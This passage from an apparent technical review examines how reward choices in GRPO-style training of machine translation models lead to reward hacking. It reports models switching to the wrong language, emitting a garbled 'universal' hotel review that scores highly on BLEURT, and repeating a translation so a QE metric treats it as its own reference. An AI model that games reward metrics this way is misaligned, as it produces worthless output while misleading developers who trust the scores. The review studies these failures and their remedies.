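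With a seven-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often responses ran over the limit. Granting the length point only for correct answers worked better. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. In translation, the equivalent would be to count readability only when the fidelity score passes a threshold. How well this worked would depend on how well the fidelity score detects bad translations.

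In another approach, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) keeps the plain sum of the rewards and changes only the number that GRPO divides by. It replaces the standard deviation of the sum with the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself.

Every output in a group still shares the same divisor, so each CorrGRPO advantage is a positive multiple of the GRPO advantage, as Hu and colleagues show. The ranking within the group therefore can't change. In the four-output example, the English output would still have the highest advantage, which would grow from 1.34 to 4.13 because the strong negative correlation makes the divisor very small.

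CorrGRPO did well on the tasks its developers chose: programming, tool use and protecting agents from malicious instructions. On four programming benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.5% of problems after CorrGRPO, compared with 47.3% after GRPO and 48.9% after GDPO. Many of the rewards in these tasks rise together, since a program that doesn't run can't pass its tests. The results therefore give little reason to expect CorrGRPO to help when an easy gain in readability outweighs a loss of fidelity.

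### Equal influence is also a choice of weights

Normalising each reward before summing still weights them implicitly. In the four-output example, it gives the same ranking as multiplying BLEURT by 3.86, the ratio of the two spreads, and then summing. The English output wins with any multiplier below 3.67, B wins between 3.67 and 5, and A wins above 5. Nobody chose 3.86, and the multiplier changes from group to group with the ratio of the spreads.

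Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, turn this into a formal objection while studying how to run a hybrid truck engine to balance fuel use, wear and emissions. They prove that summing the rewards before normalising preserves the developer's chosen weights, whereas normalising first replaces each weight wᵢ with one proportional to wᵢ ÷ σᵢ. Since the spreads σᵢ depend on the policy, the effective weights shift during training. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the same expression for language models, and Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, describe GDPO's normalisation as a form of "implicit reward weighting".

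The shifting weights can amplify noise when a score barely varies. Suppose all eight translations of a sentence score between 0.690 and 0.694 on BLEURT. The differences are probably meaningless, but normalising makes them count as much as the difference between a good translation and a bad one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread amplifies noise in GRPO's updates, and the same reasoning applies to each score that MO-GRPO normalises.

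*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related failure in practice. Several of the model's rewards were penalties that stay at zero unless something goes wrong. Normalising gave these penalties as much influence as the qualities they were meant to protect. The developers eventually left the penalties out of the normalisation and set a minimum value for the spread.

This is a good argument against treating equal influence as neutral, but it doesn't justify the plain sum. Rownak and colleagues start from costs that are already on a common scale, with weights that express a real preference. BLEURT and jReadability both run from about 0 to 1, but they don't share a scale, so there is no reason to treat a tenth of a point on one as worth a tenth of a point on the other. Summing them also sets weights, which depend on how each score happened to be designed.

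Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong when one goal matters more or one reward model is less reliable. They suggest multiplying each normalised score by a chosen weight, which then sets that score's influence relative to the others, whatever their original units.

One of their experiments supports this reply. They estimated the mean and variance of each score once, on the 2021 WMT data, and used these values throughout training. Reward hacking did not appear, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale for each reward matters more than normalising within each group. Fixed values also avoid the shifting weights, but they warn that training may become unstable because the scores differ between kinds of text. For example, Llama's average readability was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

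Jinnai (2026), one of the study's authors, has since built translation models this way. *CAT-Translate* normalised MetricX and BLEU separately and gave BLEU a tenth of the weight, because MetricX agrees better with human judgements. It kept penalties for altered formatting and wrong length outside the normalisation, so that better quality could not offset breaking those rules. OCRia-1's developers adopted the same arrangement after their first attempt failed. Jinnai inspected outputs during training and saw no sign of reward hacking. But the reward contained no readability score, and Jinnai did not compare the method with plain GRPO. The project therefore shows that weighted normalisation is practical, but does not test it on the conflict between readability and fidelity, where Llama failed.

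Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights automatically in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. They point out that giving correctness and another reward equal influence can favour a less correct output when the other reward is already close to its maximum. Their method normalises each reward and then reduces its weight as its average approaches the top of its range. With the simplest setting, the untrained Llama's two scores, 0.67 and 0.65, would get nearly equal weights. If readability reached 0.90 while BLEURT fell to 0.60, readability would have a quarter of BLEURT's weight. The method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons in mathematics. Wang and colleagues caution, though, that a reward below the top of its range may not have room to improve. Sarashina reached only 0.70 on BLEURT even when trained on BLEURT alone.

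A developer might instead add a second fidelity metric to strengthen fidelity's influence. If the two metrics agree closely, this works rather like doubling the weight on fidelity, because rewards that vary together count more than once in the sum, as Olaleye and colleagues show. They treat this overlap as a flaw and remove it after normalising, as do Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. For two rewards with equal weights, the correction used by Olaleye and colleagues changes the size of the advantages but not their order. With unequal weights, it can train the model to lower one of the rewards. In a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, the correction gave the lower-weighted reward a negative weight, and that reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

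All these weighting schemes depend on the fidelity metric giving the English output a low score. In the invented example, B could beat D only because BLEURT scored the English 0.12 lower. If BLEURT had scored the English as highly as the best Japanese translation, D would have won with any positive weights.

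## Why can a fidelity metric miss output in the wrong language?

Quality estimation (QE) metrics usually receive the source and the output but not the requested language. A good Portuguese translation of an English sentence therefore gets a good score even if the user asked for Spanish. In the Japanese experiments, Llama switched to English because the gain in readability outweighed the loss of fidelity. With a QE metric, switching may lower the fidelity score only slightly or not at all, so a model can switch languages even without a readability score in the reward.

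### How a QE model scores a translation

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers build the COMET metrics. They start from a language model such as XLM-R, which has already learned from text in about a hundred languages, and add a component that turns its internal representation of the input into a single number. They then train the network to predict the scores that human raters gave to translations in past WMT competitions. The reference-based version takes the source, the output and a reference, while CometKiwi takes only the source and the output.

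MetricX works similarly. It builds on mT5, a model trained on text in 101 languages. Liu and colleagues gave MetricX the source and the output joined into one text.

Multilingual models tend to give sentences with similar meanings similar internal representations, whatever their language. This lets one metric cover many languages, including some with few human ratings. It also makes the language of the output easy to miss, because the part of the network that produces the score may receive almost the same input for a Spanish sentence and its Catalan counterpart.

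*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a collection of 36,476 examples for testing translation metrics, includes a test for this problem. In one example, the task is to translate "Cell comes from the Latin word cella which means small room" into Spanish. To pass, a metric must score a machine translation in Spanish higher than a human translation in Catalan. The Catalan may well be the better translation of the English, so a QE model that isn't given the target language has no sound basis for scoring the Spanish higher. Zouhar and colleagues left CometKiwi out of their wrong-language experiment for the same reason.

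Copying the source is a different problem because the metric has the information it needs to detect it. A text in the source language is never a translation, so the metric could learn to give copies a low score if its training data contained enough of them. Amrhein and colleagues nevertheless expected copies to score well on QE metrics of this kind, because identical texts have identical representations.

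The metric's training data probably contain very few untranslated copies of the source text. Zouhar and colleagues point out that developers usually train these metrics on valid machine translations, which leaves the metrics unreliable on unusual outputs. Adding copies to the data might fix how the metric scores them, but adding wrong-language outputs would not help unless the metric also had information about which language the user wanted. A Catalan translation of an English sentence is correct only if the user asked for Catalan.

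### Wrong outputs that scored well

Liu and colleagues collected examples of wrong outputs with good MetricX scores, which here range from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). In the first example, the model had to translate an English sentence into Chinese. The sentence was about the shared goal of USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee to make sport safe for athletes.

| Request | Output in another language | Paraphrase in the source language | Requested language, with invented content |
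|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese (gymnastics) | Korean: −2.36 | −3.08 | −2.05 |
| English to Chinese (a doorbell company) | Japanese: −3.59 | −0.66 | −3.70 |
| English to Spanish (tuberculosis) | Portuguese: −1.85 | none given | −3.11 |
| English to Polish (dinosaur feathers) | Slovak: −3.52 | none given | −3.17 |
| French to German (workers and managers) | Italian: −0.35 | −0.37 | −0.29 |

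All of these are good scores. As a rough comparison, LLaMAX, one of the models in the study, averaged −4.99 on translations into Chinese before training. For that score, MetricX also had a reference translation, and wrong-language outputs received the minimum score.

These examples show that MetricX penalises such errors very lightly, but not whether it scores the faulty outputs above correct ones, because Liu and colleagues don't give a score for a correct translation of any of the sentences. If a correct Chinese version of the gymnastics sentence had scored −0.5, GRPO would have favoured it over the Korean.

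An example from He and colleagues does include that comparison. Their QE metric gave 2.84 to the correct English translation of the Chinese heading about Red Label whisky, and 4.58 to a German translation. (That metric uses a different scale, on which higher is also better.)

Liu and colleagues also scored the gymnastics outputs with xCOMET, another metric that works with or without a reference. The Korean translation scored 97.90 and the one with invented content scored 81.06. The English paraphrase's score is printed as −99.19, but xCOMET scores run from 0 to 100 in the rest of the paper, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint. Without it, the paraphrase would have the highest score of the wrong outputs for this sentence.

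Similarity to the source does not seem to fully explain the scores, because paraphrases in the source language don't always score best. The paraphrase of the doorbell sentence scores far better than the Japanese translation, but the paraphrase of the gymnastics sentence scores worse than the Korean, and the French and Italian outputs score almost the same. The doorbell source, as printed, also ends with the instruction "Translate it from English to Chinese". If MetricX also received that instruction, it still gave an English output a nearly perfect score.

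### Training with QE as the only reward

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual translation model, with MetricX as the only reward. Their training data covered 1,016 source-target language pairs. They chose pairs for which the model's translations were neither very good nor hopeless.

| | Before training | After training | Human references |
|---|---|---|---|
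| Output in the wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 0% |
| Average length in tokens | 83 | 40 | 62 |

Translation quality fell sharply, as measured by spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts shared word fragments. The average score dropped from 15.73 to 1.47 for translations out of the study's main test languages and from 18.81 to 3.27 for translations into them.

Like Llama in the Chinese experiment, the model already made this error before training. By the same rough calculation, about 47% of its groups of eight outputs would have contained at least one in the wrong language for GRPO to reinforce.

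It is less clear what the model wrote after training. Liu and colleagues say that QE rewards can lead a model to copy the source sentence, and that a QE model gives such a copy a perfect score. But the 92.43% figure doesn't distinguish copies from translations into some other language.

The outputs in the right language may also have been poor. When the researchers set the xCOMET score of every wrong-language output to zero, the average was only 0.01 out of 100 for translations out of the main test languages and 0.13 for translations into them. If the remaining 7.57% of outputs had been even mediocre translations, the averages should have been higher. Those outputs may have been nearly worthless, or most of them may have been in languages that xCOMET doesn't support.

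The drop in length from 83 to 40 tokens could be due to omitted content or to a change of language. Liu and colleagues use average length to measure omitted and added content, but the number of tokens also depends on the language. When they filtered their training data, they set length limits for each language from a test set that contains the same sentences in 101 languages. The limits were 10 to 50 tokens for English and 50 to 230 for Hindi, so a model that switched from Hindi to English could more than halve its token count without omitting anything.

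A second run, which added a language check to the QE reward, supports this reading. Only 3.96% of outputs were in the wrong language, and the average length was 79 tokens, close to the length before training and well above that of the references. Much of the shortening in the QE-only run may therefore have come from the change of language.

### A translation that acts as its own reference

MetricX and xCOMET work with or without a reference, so their training data includes both kinds of input. Each input is a single sequence containing the source, the output and sometimes a reference. An output can therefore make it look as if a reference is present by including text that resembles one.

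In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on the QE score alone. After training, the model wrote its translation, added the label "Chinese translation:" and repeated the translation in 100% of cases. The metric therefore received the source followed by two identical texts. According to the researchers, it treated the repeated text as a reference, which the translation matched perfectly.

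The translation it repeated for the gymnastics sentence was poor. It turned USA Gymnastics into an "American sports association" and the Olympic Committee into an "American sports supervisory body", and never mentioned gymnastics. MetricX still gave the doubled text −2.91, and xCOMET gave it 89.97. Liu and colleagues don't report scores for the translation written only once, so we don't know whether repeating it helped.

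Two eight-billion-parameter models, LLaMAX and Qwen3, did not develop this trick, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why. Small models tend to repeat themselves more often, so the larger ones may never have produced a doubled translation for GRPO to reinforce. Or they may have found an easier way to raise the score, such as switching language. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and nothing about the metric prevents a larger model from using the trick if it happens to sample it.

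### An earlier case of over-optimised QE

He et al. had described the same kind of failure in January 2024. They trained two translation models, Llama 2 and NLLB, on three QE metrics, for languages with plenty of parallel text and languages with less. They plotted how often outputs had an unusual length or were in the wrong language, but didn't give percentages.

The worst failures occurred when NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, was trained to translate among English, Ukrainian and Czech. This table shows the results with an early QE version of COMET as the reward. BLEURT and the reference-based COMET were not part of the reward, and their scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

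| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | COMET before | COMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 71.1 | 64.7 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

Average COMET rose slightly while average BLEURT fell by 18 points. The researchers inspected the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors, so BLEURT was the better guide. A developer who checked only COMET would have concluded that the training had worked. The researchers suspect that COMET missed the problem because it resembles the QE metric used as the reward. Both metrics were trained on WMT ratings.

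Their remedy was to change the reward r for a source x and translation y:

r⁺(x, y) = −∞ if y is in the wrong language, or if length(y) ÷ length(x) is below L or above U

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) otherwise

The limits L and U differ for each language pair. He et al. set them to cover the most common 50% of length ratios in their parallel text, so about half of the translations in that text would also fall outside them. Such a strict rule is workable because each update uses only the best of eight candidates, so an infinite penalty just removes a candidate from consideration.

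With the rule, NLLB's average BLEURT rose from 59.4 to 65.9 instead of falling to 41.4. Professional translators compared Llama 2's translations between English and Chinese from before and after training with the rule. They rated the later version at least as good in 92.5% of translations into Chinese and 87.3% of translations into English.

The rule wasn't always necessary. When He and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the same English, Ukrainian and Czech data, its average BLEURT rose from 58.6 to 69.6 without the rule and to 69.5 with it. A flawed QE metric therefore doesn't always cause reward hacking. The starting model also matters, probably because it determines which errors appear among the candidates.

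### Fluent and short translations

QE metrics can also misjudge translations in the right language. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia that QE models can rely too heavily on the output alone. A grammatical sentence may then get a high score even if it doesn't preserve the meaning of the source.

Zouhar and colleagues tested CometKiwi on real translations, empty outputs, and human-written sentences unrelated to the source. They then shuffled the words of the unrelated sentences.

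| Output | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| Empty | 0.315 | 0.319 | 0.537 | 0.467 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.447 | 0.391 |
| Unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.232 | 0.325 | 0.307 | 0.385 |

Shuffling an unrelated sentence makes it less fluent but no less faithful to the source. This lowered CometKiwi's score by 0.10 for English to German and 0.14 for German to English, but by less than 0.02 in either direction between English and Chinese. Real translations scored far above everything else, so CometKiwi does use the source. Fluency seems more likely to inflate the score when a translation is partly right than when it is entirely wrong.

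For translations into English, an empty output scored higher on average than an unrelated sentence. For 8 of the 550 German sources, the empty output scored higher than the real translation.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether QE metrics are also biased towards short texts. They took professional translations from English into ten languages and joined consecutive passages from the same document, up to five at a time. They treated the translations as free of errors, so the score should have stayed the same as the text grew. Instead, MetricX scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, and CometKiwi scores fell by 1.5 to 5.6. On that scale, a minor translation error takes off 4 points.

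The next experiment is closer to GRPO because it compares different translations of the same text. Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rephrase each translation five times without changing its quality, then kept the shortest and longest versions. An unbiased metric would rate the shorter one better half the time. On average, MetricX and CometKiwi rated it better in 55% to 64% of cases, depending on the metric, the translation direction and the difference in length.

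The results differ widely between language pairs, which the averages don't show. MetricX gave the better score to the shorter version in about 70% of cases for English-to-Arabic translation, but to the longer version in about two-thirds of cases for Chinese-to-English.

Zhang and colleagues trace the bias to the human ratings used to train MetricX. Long texts in that data rarely have a perfect score, because there are more places to make an error, so the metric learned to treat length itself as a sign of errors. Training a version to predict errors relative to length reduced the bias for texts of more than three passages.

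Zhang and colleagues warn that this bias could push reinforcement learning towards overly short translations that lose information. GRPO could amplify even a small preference when it divides by the spread of scores in a group. But Zhang and colleagues did not train a translation model, and each of their pairs contained two good translations, so their results don't show that a QE metric would prefer an incomplete translation to a complete one. In Liu and colleagues' run with the language check, the outputs also stayed longer than the references.

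Other evidence suggests that metrics can miss serious omissions. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared automatic metrics with human judgement and describes a translation with crucial information missing or wrong. The metrics scored it much higher than the study's guidelines for human raters would allow. This finding concerns automatic metrics in general, not just QE, and the metrics usually agreed with people about obviously invented content and reversed meanings.

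### What a reference changes

In the readability experiments, Ichihara and colleagues measured fidelity with BLEURT, which compares the output with a reference translation. A Japanese reference shows that the output should be in Japanese, so a lack of information about the requested language can't explain the English answers. BLEURT still gave the English answer about working from home a score of 0.57, only 0.12 less than the clumsy Japanese translation.

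The Chinese results suggest a penalty of about the same size. GRPO raised Llama's share of wrong-language output by 54 percentage points and lowered its average BLEURT score by 0.07. If nothing else had changed, each output that switched language would have scored about 0.13 lower. BLEURT scores fell much further in He and colleagues' experiment, by about 30 points out of 100 for Ukrainian to English, so the penalty evidently varies with the languages and the kind of output.

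Zouhar and colleagues measured how the language of a translation affects its score from the reference-based version of COMET. They replaced the Russian translations of English texts with translations into other languages, and kept the Russian references.

| Output when the request was for Russian | COMET |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
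| Unrelated Russian sentence | 0.463 |
| Empty | 0.316 |

The reference helped much more when the wrong language was very different from the right one. Ukrainian lowered the score by only 0.056, although a reader who knows only Russian would struggle with it. Even the Chinese translation scored higher than an unrelated sentence in Russian. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) similarly warns that COMET may score a Russian translation highly when the user asked for Ukrainian.

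A metric that uses a reference translation can detect wrong-language output, but its penalty may be too small to prevent it. Normalising the scores reduced wrong-language output in the readability experiments because BLEURT penalised it. Increasing the influence of a QE metric would not help in the same way, because a metric that isn't given the requested language has no basis for scoring a Korean translation below an equally good Chinese one.

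## How does the choice of fidelity metric change what goes wrong?

BLEURT, COMET and BLEU are reference-based metrics, but they miss different errors. After training on BLEURT, one model produced the same hotel review for hundreds of unrelated sentences. A wrong date barely lowers a COMET score. Text in the wrong language scores almost nothing on BLEU, but a correct translation can score just as low if its wording differs from the reference.

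### BLEURT

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) examines whether training on BLEURT improves translations or just teaches a model to exploit the metric. The models had already learned to translate into English by imitation. For each source sentence, a model produced ten candidates, and training made the one with the best BLEURT score more likely relative to the one with the worst.

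| Into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

(This early version of BLEURT has no fixed range, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the readability experiments.)

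For Japanese, crowd workers found the old and new translations about equally good, even though BLEU fell by eight points, a drop that would normally suggest serious damage. They compared both versions of 50 sentences with a reference, and preferred the new one's meaning in 26% of cases and the old one's in 29%. The rest were ties. For fluency, they preferred the new version in 24% of cases and the old in 22%. The gap of three percentage points in meaning is only one or two sentences. The wording had still changed a great deal, with the two versions differing by about 12 tokens per sentence in a test set whose sentences average 26 words.

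Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT tends to improve meaning and coverage (how much of the source a translation retains). Across German, Russian and Japanese, workers preferred the BLEURT model's coverage in 23% of cases and the old model's in 17%. For meaning, the margin was only 24% to 22%. A model trained on a smoothed version of BLEU beat the old model on meaning by more, 26% to 16%, although it narrowly lost to the BLEURT model in a direct comparison. These ratings show that BLEU can fall a lot without making translations worse for readers, but they don't establish which reward is better.

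All of these runs translated into English. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, also trained models to translate out of English, and got very different results. Their method, minimum risk training, takes 12 candidate translations for each source sentence and shifts probability towards those with higher scores, much as GRPO does. This table shows how the scores changed when BLEURT was the reward.

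| Direction | Change in BLEURT | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% |

The English-to-German model had learned to write a garbled hotel review that praises the hotel's location and staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". Two versions of the review, differing only in a capital letter, made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test outputs.

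Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". By comparison, *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, averaged 0.69 on the same version of BLEURT when translating from English into seven languages.

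BLEURT is a learned metric, and nothing in its design guarantees that the reference will affect the score. If certain patterns in the output are enough for a high score, the same sentence can score higher than an accurate translation of almost any source. Training then reinforces that sentence whenever the model produces it, whatever the source. A word-overlap metric can't fail this way, because it gives credit only for words the output shares with the reference.

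But the model must first produce the sentence. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the parallel text used to train their German model, including several copies of "The room was clean and comfortable". A model can easily generate sentences that are frequent in its training data, even when they are unrelated to the source. The researchers suspect that BLEURT's high score for the sentence comes from the metric's own training data, which include synthetic examples, but they did not test this.

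The starting model may therefore determine whether this failure occurs. When Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen on BLEURT, a language model's rating of its translations from English into seven languages rose from 65.7 to 82.0 out of 100. A general-purpose model probably has little tendency to write hotel reviews when asked to translate a news report.

If a universal translation were also easy to read, a readability score would favour it too.

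Yan and colleagues found a second metric with this weakness. BARTScore measures how probable a language model finds one text given another, so it tends to give higher scores to text that is easy to predict. A German-to-English model trained on it wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. BLEU fell by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions. With another version of BARTScore, adding a certain ending to a correct translation did not lower the score, so a model could add invented content without being penalised.

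### COMET

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) looks for errors that COMET fails to penalise. A translation model samples 100 candidates, the metric compares each candidate with all the others, and the candidate with the highest average score becomes the output. Like GRPO, this method favours samples that score highly on the metric, but it involves no training on the metric, so it can expose weaknesses before anyone pays for a training run.

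When outputs were selected with BLEU or chrF++, about 4.5% of numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. For example, one German sentence says that a musician called Green left a band in 1970, but the translation selected with COMET was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980". In another translation, the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, became "Tebboene".

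To measure the weakness, the researchers made single changes to German-to-English translations and scored them against human references. They then retrained the 2020 version with about 61,000 extra examples, mostly containing a wrong number or a misspelt name, each with its human rating lowered. This table shows how much each change lowered the score before retraining and after the strongest of three retraining attempts.

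| Change to the translation | Original COMET | Retrained COMET |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced | −0.041 | −0.472 |
| Whole number replaced | −0.111 | −0.889 |
| Name replaced | −0.212 | −0.495 |
| Ordinary noun replaced | −0.496 | −0.539 |
| German source copied | −0.472 | −0.234 |
| Unrelated sentence | −1.907 | −1.962 |

Replacing a noun lowered the original COMET score over four times as much as replacing a number. Retraining reversed this but did not fully solve the problem. When the retrained COMET was used to choose among the 100 candidates, the numbers in the chosen translations still matched the source less often than when BLEU was used. Adding more synthetic examples did not help. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that the underlying language model represents different numbers, and rare words such as names, too similarly for later training to separate them.

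Retraining also halved the penalty for copying the source. With the retrained metric, leaving the whole sentence in German lowered the score less than getting one digit wrong. A developer who adopted it to protect dates and times could therefore encourage output in the wrong language. The effect isn't consistent, since the mildest retraining raised the copying penalty to 0.690. Still, it shows why a repaired metric needs testing on errors other than the one it was meant to fix.

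A wrong number does not raise a COMET score, so training on COMET does not directly reward a model for inventing one. The risk arises when an output with a wrong number is better in some other way. If one translation of an evacuation notice is slightly clumsy and another reads well but gives the wrong hour, COMET may score the second higher, and a readability score would add to its lead. Neither paper measured whether number errors become more common when COMET is the training reward.

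Training on COMET did not cause a collapse in any of the six translation directions Yan and colleagues tested. BLEU fell by 3% to 15%, while BLEURT rose slightly in all six. This could mean that the models used different but equally good wording, though the researchers caution that metrics may share undiscovered weaknesses.

### BLEU and chrF

BLEU combines four proportions. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference:

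BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference, which discourages omissions. BLEU also multiplies the proportions of matching words and matching longer sequences, so an output scores close to zero if it shares only a few isolated names and numbers with the reference, as text in the wrong language usually does.

In Amrhein and Sennrich's study, metrics differed in how much they penalized copying the source. This table gives each metric's penalty for copying as a percentage of its penalty for an unrelated sentence.

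| Metric | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 94% | 95% |
| chrF++ | 76% | 78% |
| COMET | 25% | 66% |
| COMET, after the strongest retraining | 12% | 37% |

chrF++ penalises copies less than BLEU does because German and English share many short sequences of letters. Between English and Japanese there would be much less overlap.

The same arithmetic gives paraphrases low BLEU scores, even when they are correct. In the earlier example, the reference was "The train leaves at noon". The incorrect "The train leaves at night" has proportions of 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, for a score of 0.67. The correct "The train departs at midday" shares no sequence of three words with the reference, so it scores zero, the same as an answer in the wrong language. Most software avoids this zero by replacing zero counts with small values, but the mistranslation would still score much higher.

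BLEU also gives a model little to learn from when its candidates are similar. Shu and colleagues point out that two outputs score the same if they differ only in words that don't match the reference, however serious the difference. These ties are common and produce no useful update. In their experiments, training on smoothed BLEU raised BLEU by less than one point in every language. Yan and colleagues also saw almost no change, partly because they had already used BLEU to choose their starting models.

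Even a metric like BLEU that gives no credit for the wrong language may not stop a model from switching languages. An output that switches can lose only the BLEU score that a proper translation would have earned. In the example from Ichihara and colleagues, the English answer about working from home gained 0.59 on readability. If BLEU had replaced BLEURT in the sum, the Japanese translation would have needed a BLEU score of at least 0.59 to get the higher total. Few translations score that high. The models of Shu and colleagues ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. So replacing BLEURT with BLEU probably would not have prevented the failure without also changing the weights.

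### Combining word overlap with a learned metric

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, compared three rewards for translation between English and Chinese: BLEU, the QE metric CometKiwi, and the sum of the two. They trained Qwen models with GRPO, using eight outputs per source sentence and no KL penalty. The models wrote some reasoning before each translation and were also rewarded separately for correct formatting. The results here are for the seven-billion-parameter model. None of the rewards included XCOMET.

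| Direction | Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | none | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| English to Chinese | BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| English to Chinese | both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |
| Chinese to English | none | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| Chinese to English | BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
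| Chinese to English | CometKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Chinese to English | both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

Training on BLEU alone made the Chinese-to-English translations match the references more closely but lowered scores on both learned metrics. For English-to-Chinese translation with a smaller model of three billion parameters, the same training more than doubled BLEU, from 15.90 to 33.70, but lowered XCOMET from 67.13 to 65.67. Feng and colleagues describe the resulting style as literal.

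Training on CometKiwi alone lowered the larger model's English-to-Chinese BLEU by eight points, about as much as Shu and colleagues saw for Japanese. XCOMET rose by more than nine points, but it resembles CometKiwi and may miss the same errors. Without human ratings, nobody can tell whether the model was paraphrasing well or changing the source's meaning.

The combined reward kept most of the gain on CometKiwi and gave a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone, in both translation directions and at both model sizes. This may be because CometKiwi gives different scores to candidates with the same BLEU score, so more groups produce a useful update.

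In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 sentence pairs from ten domains, including law, medicine and fiction. When a COMET-type metric was the only reward, the model's score on that metric rose while its BLEU score fell rapidly. The researchers report that the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. When they trained their final models on BLEU and COMET together, both scores rose.

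This fits the other evidence, but Ye and colleagues give few details. They show the fall in BLEU only as a curve and don't make clear whether the reward was the reference-based COMET or CometKiwi. The difference matters because only COMET uses a reference, which can reveal a copy. A caption elsewhere in the paper also describes translation quality as improving under every reward. Their final models also differed in that they first learned from worked examples of reasoning and had a penalty for repetition, so the improvement may not be due to BLEU alone.

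Yan and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they knew which failure they wanted to prevent. They repeated the English-to-German training with BLEURT plus a second metric, either COMET or BERTScore, which matches individual words of the output and the reference by meaning. The hotel review disappeared in both cases.

They confirmed this with entropy, which measures how varied a set of outputs is. The human references scored 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically no two were identical. The model trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58 bits, equivalent to 96 equally common sentences. Adding either second metric brought entropy back to 11.55 bits. COMET scores also rose by about 14.5% with the BLEURT and COMET reward, whereas they had fallen below zero with BLEURT alone.

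The second metric needs to penalise the particular output that the first metric overrates, by more than the first metric rewards it, but it doesn't have to count words to do this. COMET could work for the hotel review because it gives unrelated sentences very low scores. It would work poorly with CometKiwi if the problem were a copied source sentence, since both can score copies too highly.

### Judges that compare translations

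Yang and colleagues argue that scoring each translation separately is a poor fit for GRPO. They found that a language model rating translations one at a time often gives full marks to several that differ in quality, so GRPO can't learn from the difference. The judge may also miss a fluent mistranslation when it has no better version to compare it with.

Their reward model, GRRM, reads the source and all the candidates together. It writes a comparison, ranks the candidates and gives each a score consistent with the ranking. The researchers first trained it on Chinese–English rankings from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used reinforcement learning to raise this reward:

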